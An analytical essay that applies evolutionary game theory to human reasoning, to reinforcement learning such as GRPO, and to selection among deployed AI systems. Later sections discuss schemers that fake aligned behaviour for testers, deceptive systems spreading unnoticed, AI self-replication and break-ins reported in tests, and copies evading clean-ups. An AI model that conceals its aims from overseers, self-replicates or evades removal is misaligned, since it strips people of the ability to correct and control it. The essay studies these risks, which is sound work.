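How much this helps in the team-effort game depends on who works with whom. Two permanent partners can agree on high effort and earn 5 immediately. If 100 people all work with one another equally often, at least 61 have to agree for them to earn more than 3. In Ellison's ring, everyone has to agree, because any smaller high-effort group shrinks from its ends. Newton's groups move only if they gain at once, so they wouldn't follow the planner's route either.

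### Would selection favour deeper thinkers?

Selection could also act on reasoning ability itself. Stahl's *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (1991) mixes players who always use the same strategy with "smart" players, who choose a sensible reply to what less smart players do. The smart players don't take over. In games where reasoning leads to a single strategy, fixed players who happen to use it survive too, because they do just as well as the smart ones.

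*Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012) uses types that differ in how many steps they reason. Type 0 picks a strategy at random, type 1 plays the best reply to type 0, type 2 plays the best reply to type 1, and so on. In Hawk-Dove, a Dove earns 1 on average against someone who picks at random and a Hawk earns 0.5, so type 1 plays Dove and type 2 plays Hawk. A population of these two types therefore settles at 40% type 2, the same as the share of Hawks in a population of Hawks and Doves. Mohlin found that lower and higher types coexist under plausible conditions. This fits experiments on unfamiliar games, in which most people seem to reason one or two steps. An earlier version, *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009), also identifies games in which the highest types take over.

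Deeper reasoning doesn't help in the team-effort game. Low effort is the better reply to someone who picks at random or chooses low effort, so every type above 0 chooses it. Nax and Newton (2021), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, proved a much more general result. If people are less likely to make an error the more payoff it loses them, risk-dominant behaviour emerges in the long run, however many steps they reason. These people try to predict what others are about to do, but they don't consider how their own choice will affect what others do later.

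Looking further ahead can even be a handicap. In a short version of the centipede game, the first player can stop and take 10, leaving the other with 0. If the first player passes, the second can take 100 and leave 9. If the second passes too, the first can take 1,000 and leave 99, or pass again, which gives the first player 999 and the second 10,000. A first player who uses backward induction stops immediately and takes 10. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, found that limited reasoning evolves in such a game if individuals sometimes reason wrongly and the later gains are tempting enough.

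Heller (2015), in *Three steps ahead*, studied foresight in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose length is uncertain. Players differ in how long before the end they learn when it will come. One-step players cooperate until the last round. Three-step players also defect in the second-last round, and in the third-last if they recognise their partner as another three-step player. Suppose two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 6 while the partner gets 0. If players recognise a partner's type half the time, these are their average earnings over the last three rounds:

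| | With a one-step partner | With a three-step partner |
|---|---|---|
| One-step player earns | 11 | 6 |
| Three-step player earns | 12 | 5 |

The payoffs have the same form as in Hawk-Dove, and the population settles at an even split between the two types. A player known to be short-sighted has an advantage, because a three-step partner can safely cooperate for one more round. The result doesn't require a penalty for long foresight. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, also explain limited sophistication without assuming a biological penalty.

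If the payoff from cooperation is high enough, Heller's mix is the only stable one in which players begin by cooperating. But it breaks down if players almost never or almost always recognise each other's type. Foresight in the model covers only when the game will end.

### Strategies that aren't on the list

Foresight doesn't help if nobody has thought of the right strategy. Mailath argues that a population can't settle permanently on anything other than a Nash equilibrium, because somebody should eventually notice a better strategy. But he admits in a footnote that people might never think of a strategy that nobody plays.

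Partners in the team-effort game might, for example, each leave a deposit of 3 with a third person. Anyone who chooses low effort while the partner chooses high loses the deposit to the partner. High effort then earns 3 against low effort instead of 0, and low effort earns 0 against high effort instead of 3, so nobody who has left a deposit does worse by choosing high effort than low. The original game had no such option. A modeller can add it once someone has described it, but the model doesn't explain how anyone came up with it.

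Adaptive dynamics replaces the short list of strategies with a continuous range, where each strategy is a number such as body size or amount of effort. Nearly everyone in the population starts with the same value. Now and then a mutant appears with a slightly different one, and if it does better than the residents it usually replaces them, so the population's value changes in small steps.

Suppose two animals share a task and each puts in an effort x between 0 and 1. If their total effort is t, each gets a benefit of 8t − 2t², and each pays a cost of 7x − 3x² for its own effort. The table shows how much more a rare mutant earns than the residents:

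| Residents' effort | Mutant with 0.1 less effort | Mutant with 0.1 more effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | −0.05 |

Selection raises effort when it is low and lowers it when it is high, so the population approaches an effort of 0.5. At that point, mutants with higher or lower effort do better than the residents. The population splits into two types, which move apart until half the animals put in full effort and the other half none. The average payoff falls from 3.25 to 3, but no mutant with intermediate effort can invade.

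In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg (2013) call a value convergence stable if nearby populations gradually approach it, and evolutionarily stable if no nearby mutant can invade. An effort of 0.5 is convergence stable but not evolutionarily stable, so the ordinary ESS test would reject it without showing that selection leads populations to it.

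This is an improvement, because two specialised types emerge from a population in which everyone was alike. But the types differ only in how much effort they make. The modeller chose that trait and fixed the payoff for every amount in advance. A deposit scheme isn't an amount of effort, so no series of small changes in effort leads to it. Innovative dynamics don't produce it either, because the unused strategies people can try all come from the modeller's list. An inventor can change the options, and can compare many ideas without trying any of them.

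### Decisions that come up only once

Selection can't act on a decision that arises only once. There is no population divided among the possible choices, no record of which choice did well, and no later round in which a successful choice could spread.

Suppose two governments face a crisis that resembles Hawk-Dove, over a weapon that nobody has used before. The 40% from the population model describes a long series of contests and doesn't predict what these two governments will do. If each independently attacked with probability 0.4, the probability that both attacked would be 0.16. In a population, the average payoff includes the injuries from such fights and the survivors go on to further contests, but the two governments might not get another round.

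Selection can also favour a rule that leads to disaster. Suppose a reckless rule spreads 10% faster per generation than a careful one, but each generation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe caused by recklessness. If 1% of the population is reckless at first, about 99% will be after 100 generations without a catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding one for that long is 90%. Selection corrects the mistake afterwards if the catastrophe kills only the reckless, but not if it kills everyone.

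The usual reply is that no decision is completely new. Mailath credits Andrew Postlewaite and Larry Samuelson with observing that real life has no one-shot games and no truly final offers. Experimental subjects bring rules of thumb from ordinary life, which may work badly until the subjects get used to the artificial setting. Someone who refuses a low offer from an anonymous stranger may be following a rule that works well with neighbours, who will remember the refusal. Mohlin applies similar reasoning to choosing a career or a mate, which people do too rarely to learn much from experience. Selection can still act on people's general way of reasoning, according to how well it serves them across many games.

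This works only if one can say which games belong together. Suppose people follow a single rule in everything that looks like joint work, and that 60% of these encounters are team-effort games and 40% are Prisoner's Dilemmas with Axelrod's payoffs. If everyone chooses high effort or cooperation, they average 4.2, while a mutant who chooses low effort or defection averages 3.8, so cooperation is stable even in the Prisoner's Dilemmas. If the proportions are reversed, the mutant averages 4.2 and the others 3.8. If people can tell the two games apart, selection favours defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemmas whatever the proportions.

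The prediction for a new game therefore depends on which familiar games people treat it like. A modeller who decides this after seeing what people do can explain almost anything. If someone refuses a low offer, the modeller can say they treated the game like bargaining with a neighbour, and if they accept, like buying something in a shop. The reply yields testable predictions only if the modeller can identify those familiar games beforehand, and evolutionary game theory doesn't provide a general way to do that.

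### Learning what others want

Players can also handle new games by learning something that carries over from earlier ones. Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, describe a game in which players take turns and new outcomes keep appearing. Naive players treat each new situation as a separate problem, while more sophisticated players work out from earlier choices which outcomes the others prefer.

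Suppose two players have two options each, so the game can end in four ways. With 20 known outcomes, there are 160,000 ways to assign them to the four endings, but only 190 pairs of outcomes for the second player to rank. One more outcome adds 34,481 possible games and only 20 pairs. Players who learn others' preferences can therefore keep up with new outcomes that arrive too fast for players who learn each game separately. Robalino and Robson proved that if new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate, selection favours players who learn others' preferences and then use backward induction, even if this ability itself slightly reduces fitness. In Stahl's model, a player with a lucky fixed choice did as well as a smart player because the game stayed the same, but a choice that suits one game won't keep suiting new ones.

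*Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* reports that Tit for Tat does very badly in simulated tournaments where the game keeps changing. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that having a separate rule for every situation may reduce fitness so much that selection favours agents who consistently pursue a goal.

In these models, new situations lead selection to produce something close to the deliberating player. But Robalino and Robson acknowledge that the novelty is limited. Their game always has the same structure, and players know at once how much they value each new outcome. A government in a crisis over an untried weapon may not know how bad a war would be for itself, let alone how its opponent ranks the possible outcomes.

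## Does training select among an AI's behaviours as a population would?

Selection can't act on a decision that comes up only once, but developers train an AI system on the same kinds of task many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, they score what the system does, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's policy, the rule by which it turns inputs into actions, usually involves chance, so it may give one answer to a question 70% of the time and another 20%. These probabilities resemble the shares of a population that use each strategy, and under some learning rules they change in exactly the same way.

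### A learner that follows the replicator equation

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) studies a learning rule that psychologists proposed in the 1950s. The learner picks an action at random, using its current probabilities, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rule then closes a fraction of the gap between that action's probability and 1, and shrinks every other probability by the same fraction, which equals the reward times a small step size.

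In a simple example, a learner chooses behaviours A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the behaviours always earn rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The average reward is 0.56. With a step size of 0.1, trying C raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.181, while trying A lowers it to 0.095 and trying B lowers it to 0.094. On average, C's probability rises by 0.0034 per trial. The replicator equation gives C a rate of change of 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.56) = 0.034, which equals 0.0034 when multiplied by the step size. The equation gives −0.042 for A and +0.008 for B.

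The learner never calculates the average reward. Even A becomes more likely each time the learner tries it, and its probability falls overall only because trying B and C lowers it by more than A's own rewards raise it.

Any single run is noisy, but Börgers and Sarin proved that the learner's path approaches that of the replicator dynamics as the step size shrinks. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the result for any fixed, finite period. Over longer periods, luck can decide the outcome, as in a finite population. With a step size of 0.1, the learner in the example has about a 1 in 700 chance of never trying anything but A.

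### Two kinds of gradient

Modern systems usually store a score for each option and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the score. Training then moves the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, called the gradient. That direction depends on how one measures the size of a change. The ordinary gradient uses the change in the scores, and the natural gradient uses the change in the resulting probabilities.

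Under the natural gradient, each score rises at a rate equal to the behaviour's reward minus the average, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) builds a learning method on this match. Under the ordinary gradient, the difference is also multiplied by the behaviour's current probability, which holds rare behaviours back:

| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Change under the natural gradient | Change under the ordinary gradient |
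|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.042 | −0.0123 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.008 | +0.0065 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.034 | +0.0058 |

With the ordinary gradient, B at first gains more probability than C, although B's reward is barely above average. C still overtakes B eventually. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the probability of every behaviour with less than the highest reward shrinks towards zero.

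They also proved that if two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps pulling further ahead. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, a 2 to 1 ratio between them would stay the same.

### GRPO as selection

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common method for training language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score, usually divides by the spread of the scores, and makes the above-average answers more likely.

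*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) treats all answers that take the same approach as one behaviour, and derives how the probabilities of these behaviours change when training steps are small. Plain GRPO follows the ordinary gradient, so it produces a distorted version of the replicator equation.

Developers often add a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the penalty measures divergence from the model as it was just before the update, Rad and colleagues obtain the replicator equation. With a fixed reference model instead, such as the model at the start of training, the probability of a wrong answer settles at a stable level between 0 and 1.

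The best balance of reward and penalty comes from multiplying each probability in the reference by e^(reward ÷ penalty weight) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, with a weight of 0.5, the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.60, 0.21 and 0.19. If the reference is fixed, training stops there. If the new model becomes the reference after each step, the multiplication is repeated, and C's probability is more than 99% after ten steps.

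Without a fixed reference, GRPO shares some other features of selection. It can't introduce an approach that the model never uses. Chance also strongly affects rare approaches, because one that the model uses 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups of eight answers. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift. When several approaches are correct, the one that was most common at the start replaces the others. This may help explain why GRPO can make a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, a finding that *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites from earlier work.

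The equations also predict that training with unreliable scoring should help if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and do harm if it accepts wrong answers more often. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 programming problems with deliberate errors in the scoring. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt.

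| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The boundary matches the equations' prediction. But any method that makes rewarded answers more likely should have the same boundary, so the experiment provides little evidence about the replicator equation in particular. The result in the last row is also more extreme than expected from such a small bias. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have started writing answers that were too long, which the software cut off and scored as zero.

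### Behaviours that training doesn't test

Selection acts on a whole strategy based on the parts that affect payoffs. In the small ultimatum game, once nobody made low offers, selection no longer affected how responders would have reacted to one. The result can be worse in training, because an untested behaviour can spread or disappear along with a tested one.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a small model that answered questions in one of two ways, each about half the time. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. They then trained the model only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B. The model could still have answered the B questions as Bob, but training had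 made it almost always answer as Alice.

A larger version had six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, each of which answered three labels and refused the other three. After training on A, D and F, the model used the one policy that answered all three, and its accuracy on B, C and E fell to zero.

Regular retraining didn't solve the problem. In a third experiment, the labels were years, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first the model mostly used the 2024 policy. After training on 2025 questions, it used the 2025 policy 81% of the time, and after training on 2026 questions, it used the 2026 policy 96% of the time. It never answered a question labelled 2027.

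The 2026 policy also answered 2025 questions correctly, so the two policies tied in the first round of retraining. The transcripts used to build the model had contained the 2025 and 2026 policies in a ratio of 3 to 1. The replicator equation would have preserved that ratio, leaving the 2025 policy at about 75% rather than 81%. The small difference is in the direction that the ordinary gradient predicts, though it could have other causes.

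These experiments show that selection among policies can happen inside a network, but Barzdukas and colleagues put the policies there themselves and gave them obvious labels. It is harder to tell whether ordinary models contain policies that are so clearly separated.

### Which motives get reinforced?

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a special case of the behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris set out in 2025. The model concerns "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside an AI that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. Some patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the AI expects to produce a certain result.

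Suppose developers reward a coding system for passing tests and for pleasing another model that rates its work, and one of the tests is faulty, so that only wrong code passes. A system that simply wants to write what the user asked for will fail that test. Three other kinds of motivation would earn the full reward:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or the influence over later behaviour that reward brings.
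- A schemer has some other long-term goal and seeks reward because it expects to be able to pursue the goal once developers put it to use.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing whatever tests are there and pleasing the rater, that happens to add up to the best-scoring behaviour.

All three pass the faulty test, so developers can't tell them apart by their behaviour in training, but they may act very differently later. If developers openly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, a system that wants reward will accept. A schemer may refuse, because accepting would give developers a reason to retrain it. A kludge might go on behaving much as it did in training, or do something nobody expected, depending on its motives.

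Since the three get the same reward, which one a network acquires depends, in this model, on the prior, which covers everything else that makes a network more likely to acquire one motivation than another. Earlier training text may favour human-like motives, and training may favour motives that are simple to represent or quick to act on. One argument for expecting schemers is that a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, but the number of such goals is weak evidence without some idea of how readily a network learns each one.

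The prior can also outweigh fitness, because developers stop training before systems find the best-scoring behaviour, and a system can't be rewarded for a way of cheating it never tries. Developers also test systems and retrain those they dislike, which adds another round of selection. This should remove systems that openly chase reward, but it may spare a schemer that knows what the testers want to see.

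This approach resembles the earlier models of evolved preferences. In those models, a preference usually spreads or dies out because of what it makes people do in the game being studied. Here, however, the main worry is what a motivation will make an AI do in situations that were never part of the selection.

A later clarification of the model acknowledges that it leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on an AI's motives. A system that thinks about its own aims could change them for reasons unrelated to what training rewarded. This is a large omission because reflection is the part of the deliberating player that a selection model is least able to replace. The clarification also predicts that motives will change after training as systems share memories and communicate, much as human culture changes.

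### One network is not a population

In a population of Hawks and Doves, the two types are different animals. A trained model is a single system that sometimes does one thing and sometimes another, so it is closer to an animal with a mixed strategy. Its behaviours don't reproduce, and a behaviour's "share" is only the probability that the model will produce it.

An AI's behaviours also share parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the example with A, B and C, each behaviour has its own score, and in this case *Neural Replicator Dynamics* recovers the standard replicator step. In a large network, a change that makes one answer more likely usually affects many others, including answers to questions that weren't in the training. That is how training Barzdukas and colleagues' model on label A changed what it did with label B. A network can also learn a behaviour that was never rewarded,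 if that behaviour depends on the same parameters as one that was.

The source of variation is different too. Mutations are random with respect to usefulness, whereas a gradient gives the direction to change each parameter to make better-scoring answers more likely. Evolution strategies are closer to the biological process because they make random changes to a network's parameters, then move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* finds that models trained this way can solve a broader range of problems over many attempts than models trained with GRPO. Gradient training is still partly blind, because the gradient is calculated from the answers the model happened to produce.

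Learning can also follow evolutionary dynamics other than the replicator equation. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025) designed learners that store recent rewards and follow the Brown–von Neumann–Nash or Smith dynamics. In a simulated game of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose payoffs changed twice, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash version adapted faster than two methods that averaged the replicator dynamics over time.

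### When does the reward depend on others?

In the example, C earns 0.9 no matter how often the learner uses it, so the average reward can only rise. In Hawk-Dove, the average can also fall. When a system trains alone with fixed rewards, there is no game, and selection is a form of ordinary optimization.

Rewards for variety are one exception. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards that depend on the other answers in the same group. Suppose the model writes two answers at a time, and both get a bonus if they differ. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes the bonus completely, so the model never learns to vary its answers. In larger groups some of the bonus remains, but always less than half.

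GRPO rewards each answer for beating the others in its group, even if it does so by lowering their scores. A lone Hawk in a small group of animals can gain an advantage in the same way. Gao and colleagues used GRPO, with two samples per question, to train a model to reproduce the spread of human answers to opinion questions. The model moved towards always giving the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that rewards each answer for its effect on the whole group reduced the error to 0.08.

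The more familiar kind of frequency dependence appears when separate learners train against one another. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) analysed a population in which each learner has its own probability of cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A learner gains b if its partner cooperates, and always gains an extra c by defecting. If learners meet at random, they all end up defecting.

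The result can change if two learners stay together only when both have cooperated. Cooperating then lowers a learner's payoff by c in the present round but improves its chance of keeping a cooperative partner, which helps only if some learners cooperate more often than others. With two rounds per encounter, cooperation increases if b times the variance in the learners' probabilities of cooperating is greater than 2c. Suppose half the learners cooperate 10% of the time and half 90%. The variance is 0.16, so b must exceed 12.5 times c. Longer encounters make the condition easier to meet, but on average the population still does not reach full cooperation.

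If the learners are identical copies of one model, they all cooperate with the same probability, so the variance is zero. Choosing partners then makes no difference, and the copies learn to defect no matter how long their encounters last.

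## Does selection act on AI systems once they are in use?

After training, AI systems form another kind of population. Companies sell them, users adapt them to their own work, and rivals imitate the successful ones, so some systems spread while others disappear. People have disagreed since 2023 about whether this is natural selection and whether it is a cause for concern.

### The case for expecting selfish AI

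Richard Lewontin, who had earlier modelled evolution as a game against nature, reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI systems will meet all three.

AI systems will vary because an army, a company and a private user want different things from an assistant. They will resemble their predecessors because developers build new versions from old ones, and even a system trained from scratch reuses designs and data that worked before. Lewontin's second condition doesn't require exact copying, which fits Godfrey-Smith's view that selection can happen without replicators. People will also adopt and imitate some systems more than others. Hendrycks defines a system's fitness as the extent to which it spreads, and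 compares AI with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and its successor, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread, often at the expense of others. This behaviour doesn't require selfish intent, just as a liver fluke doesn't need any to make an ant climb a blade of grass. Being useful helps a system spread, as does merely seeming useful or being hard to switch off. A system so entangled in a company's daily work that removing it would cause chaos is more likely to still be there in five years than one that is easy to remove.

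Hendrycks thinks competition makes this worse. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system can do everything the first can, and more. If breaking a rule earns it an extra 10 and getting caught loses it 100, it gains on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Companies that insist on stricter rules, or on checking every decision, then lose ground to those that don't.

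However, extra options are an advantage only if nobody reacts to them. In Heller's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player known to be short-sighted did well because its partner could safely cooperate for longer. Similarly, customers and business partners may prefer a system they know won't break the law.

Hendrycks also points out that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves and perform much better, but nobody fully understands how they work. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it isn't evidence that the resulting systems are selfish.

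The argument is entirely verbal. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a Marginal Revolution post, and asked Hendrycks for a formal model, since biology and economics have many models of such processes. He wanted the model to assume that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the systems that please them, and that they can use contracts to get good work out of an AI, as they do with employees.

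A small model shows that the first assumption isn't enough to answer the question. Suppose an honest system does work worth 9 to its users, while a deceptive one does work worth 6 but makes it look worth 10. Each system's share of the market grows in proportion to how valuable its work looks. If nobody checks, the deceptive system goes from 1% of the market to half of it in about 44 rounds. If users discover the true value in a fraction q of cases, the deceptive system's work looks worth 10 − 4q on average, so it spreads only if q is below a quarter. People make every decision about copying in this model and all of them are trying to get good work, but the outcome depends on how well they can judge it.

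### Breeding is selection too

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify what does the selecting, so they cover dog breeding as well as selection in the wild. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Fighting dogs became vicious because their breeders wanted them to be. Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks uses these broad conditions to show that selection will act on AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a purpose in mind.

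Boudry and Friederich support this with a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which treats being "Darwinian" as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, small random variations arise in each generation, offspring inherit them from one or two parents, and the population gradually improves. Slime moulds and empires are marginal cases. AI development differs from the clear cases in several ways. Companies borrow from one another, so a system can inherit features from many lines at once. Engineers replace whole designs in one go, with some idea of what the change will do. Most important, in their view, people with foresight decide which systems continue.

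Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are much more domesticated than cats. GPT-5 didn't come about through GPT-4 producing slightly altered copies of itself that then competed. Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for killing.

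But competition might force developers to breed AI systems that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power, both dangerous technologies, became safer in competitive industries. Customers avoid airlines that crash, and regulators learn from each accident. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

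These cases refute the idea that competition always erodes safety, but it may be more likely to do so in AI. Boudry and Friederich concede that engineers understand AI less well than nuclear reactors, and that AI has many more uses, so regulators can't concentrate on a few well-understood kinds of failure. Plane crashes also become public, whereas the deceptive system in the small model succeeds because most of its failures go unnoticed.

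A system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it was already selfish, so the argument can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true of a system that plans to deceive, but selection can also spread misleading behaviour that involves no plan, just as it spread the false eyes on some moths' wings that deceive birds.

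Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, and the copies varied, they would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Many generations of competition for computing power and money could then produce systems that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection among very intelligent systems would remain blind for long, because such systems could plan their own successors. The theory would then need a deliberating player again, in this case an AI.

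### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on what they call evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral systems.

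Selfishness evolves readily in ecosystems, even among very simple programs. In Tierra, a simulated world that researchers keep sealed off from other computers, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve that exploit other programs, followed by parasites that exploit the first ones.

Müller and his co-authors think some current techniques are getting closer to this. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests whether the new version is better at coding, including the coding needed to improve itself. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people wrote the tests and so still determine what succeeds. None of the programs reproduces outside the experiment.

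The two sides disagree more seriously about whether breeding is safe. Breeding cows for milk didn't affect whether farmers could control them. But developers breed AI systems for intelligence, and Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that this will make them better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry answers that programmers have been making chess programs stronger for decades without making them any harder to control. His example is weaker than it looks, because a better chess program is better only at chess, whereas a system that improves at writing software and persuading people is gaining the skills it would need to escape. But Boudry's underlying point, that selecting for the ability to escape needn't produce a tendency to try, still holds.

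Müller and his co-authors also doubt that anyone fully controls the breeding. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set by training, so anyone can copy and modify the models. Users may prefer versions that keep people hooked or get past filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops and animals without a central plan. He argues that because they wanted different things, selection was less likely to push every breed in the same direction. He blames people who breed systems to be addictive, as one would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes. That seems a fair judgment of who is responsible, but it does little to show that such systems won't spread.

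Boudry published a short version of his answer in PNAS. That July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their outward behaviour and will therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have less than a one in ten chance of revealing it, while a million uses will produce about ten failures. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by behaviour, and had no idea how genes worked. But millions of people may be using copies of the same AI system, so a rare defect in it can affect far more people than a rare defect in one dog.

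The reply also appealed to the precautionary principle, by which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objected that precaution also harms people, and gave the example of countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them.

In the same essay, Boudry argues that a language model can't deceive people in the sense that matters in biology. In his view, a gene for deception spreads because deception works, but a released model's future doesn't depend on whether it misleads anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his argument about domestication, which relies on developers retraining models that mislead people. If deception affects which versions developers keep, there is a feedback loop from one version to the next. That loop has run for very few generations by biological standards, which seems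 a better reason for calm than the claim that it doesn't exist.

The dispute is about who controls reproduction and what they select for. Boudry thinks who is in control nearly settles the matter, because he expects people to select against dangerous traits as long as they are in charge. Hendrycks, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that people in charge may select for dangerous traits without meaning to. In the small model of honest and deceptive systems, people control all the copying, and either side can be right, depending on how often users check.

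### If a system escapes

By 2026, two of the conditions for an ecosystem looked more likely to be met. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to make the copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour. The systems reproduced without human approval, but selection also requires copies to differ and to pass those differences on to their own copies.

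Both sides expect that an evolving system would be hard to eradicate, because each attempt would leave behind the copies that were best at avoiding it. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and one of them has a change that makes it harder to detect. Each copy becomes twenty between clean-ups, and each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the changed ones. On average, the number of ordinary copies shrinks to a fifth each round, while the number of changed copies doubles. After six rounds, 64 copies of each type remain. After twenty, there are about a million copies again, nearly all of them changed.

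In the example, human control over reproduction doesn't have to be absolute, although the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research concludes that it must be. If each clean-up removed more than 95% of the changed copies, they would die out too, unless an even better-hidden variant appeared first. Defenders have to remove copies faster than the copies multiply, and keep doing so as the copies change.

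Boudry thinks that feral AI will probably appear eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Both comparisons are reassuring about slow or simple opponents. Most computer viruses change only when somebody rewrites them. Boudry makes an exception for a system that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, though he finds this very implausible.

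Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, much as his opponents do. A ban would need a way to tell when a system had come too close to what it prohibits. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as testing the model for dangerous abilities.

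### Tournaments with reasoning players

Researchers have begun to test language models in the kinds of games that Axelrod used. Selection occurs only if something becomes more or less common because of how well it does. A language model can also change its behaviour by reasoning about the game, which is easy to mistake for selection. The experiments measure success in points, so they can't show whether harmful traits help real products spread.

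Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. A typical population had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as Tit for Tat, and of two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. After every round, a match ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or, in one tournament, 75%. The language models received this probability and the match history, and had to explain each move before making it.

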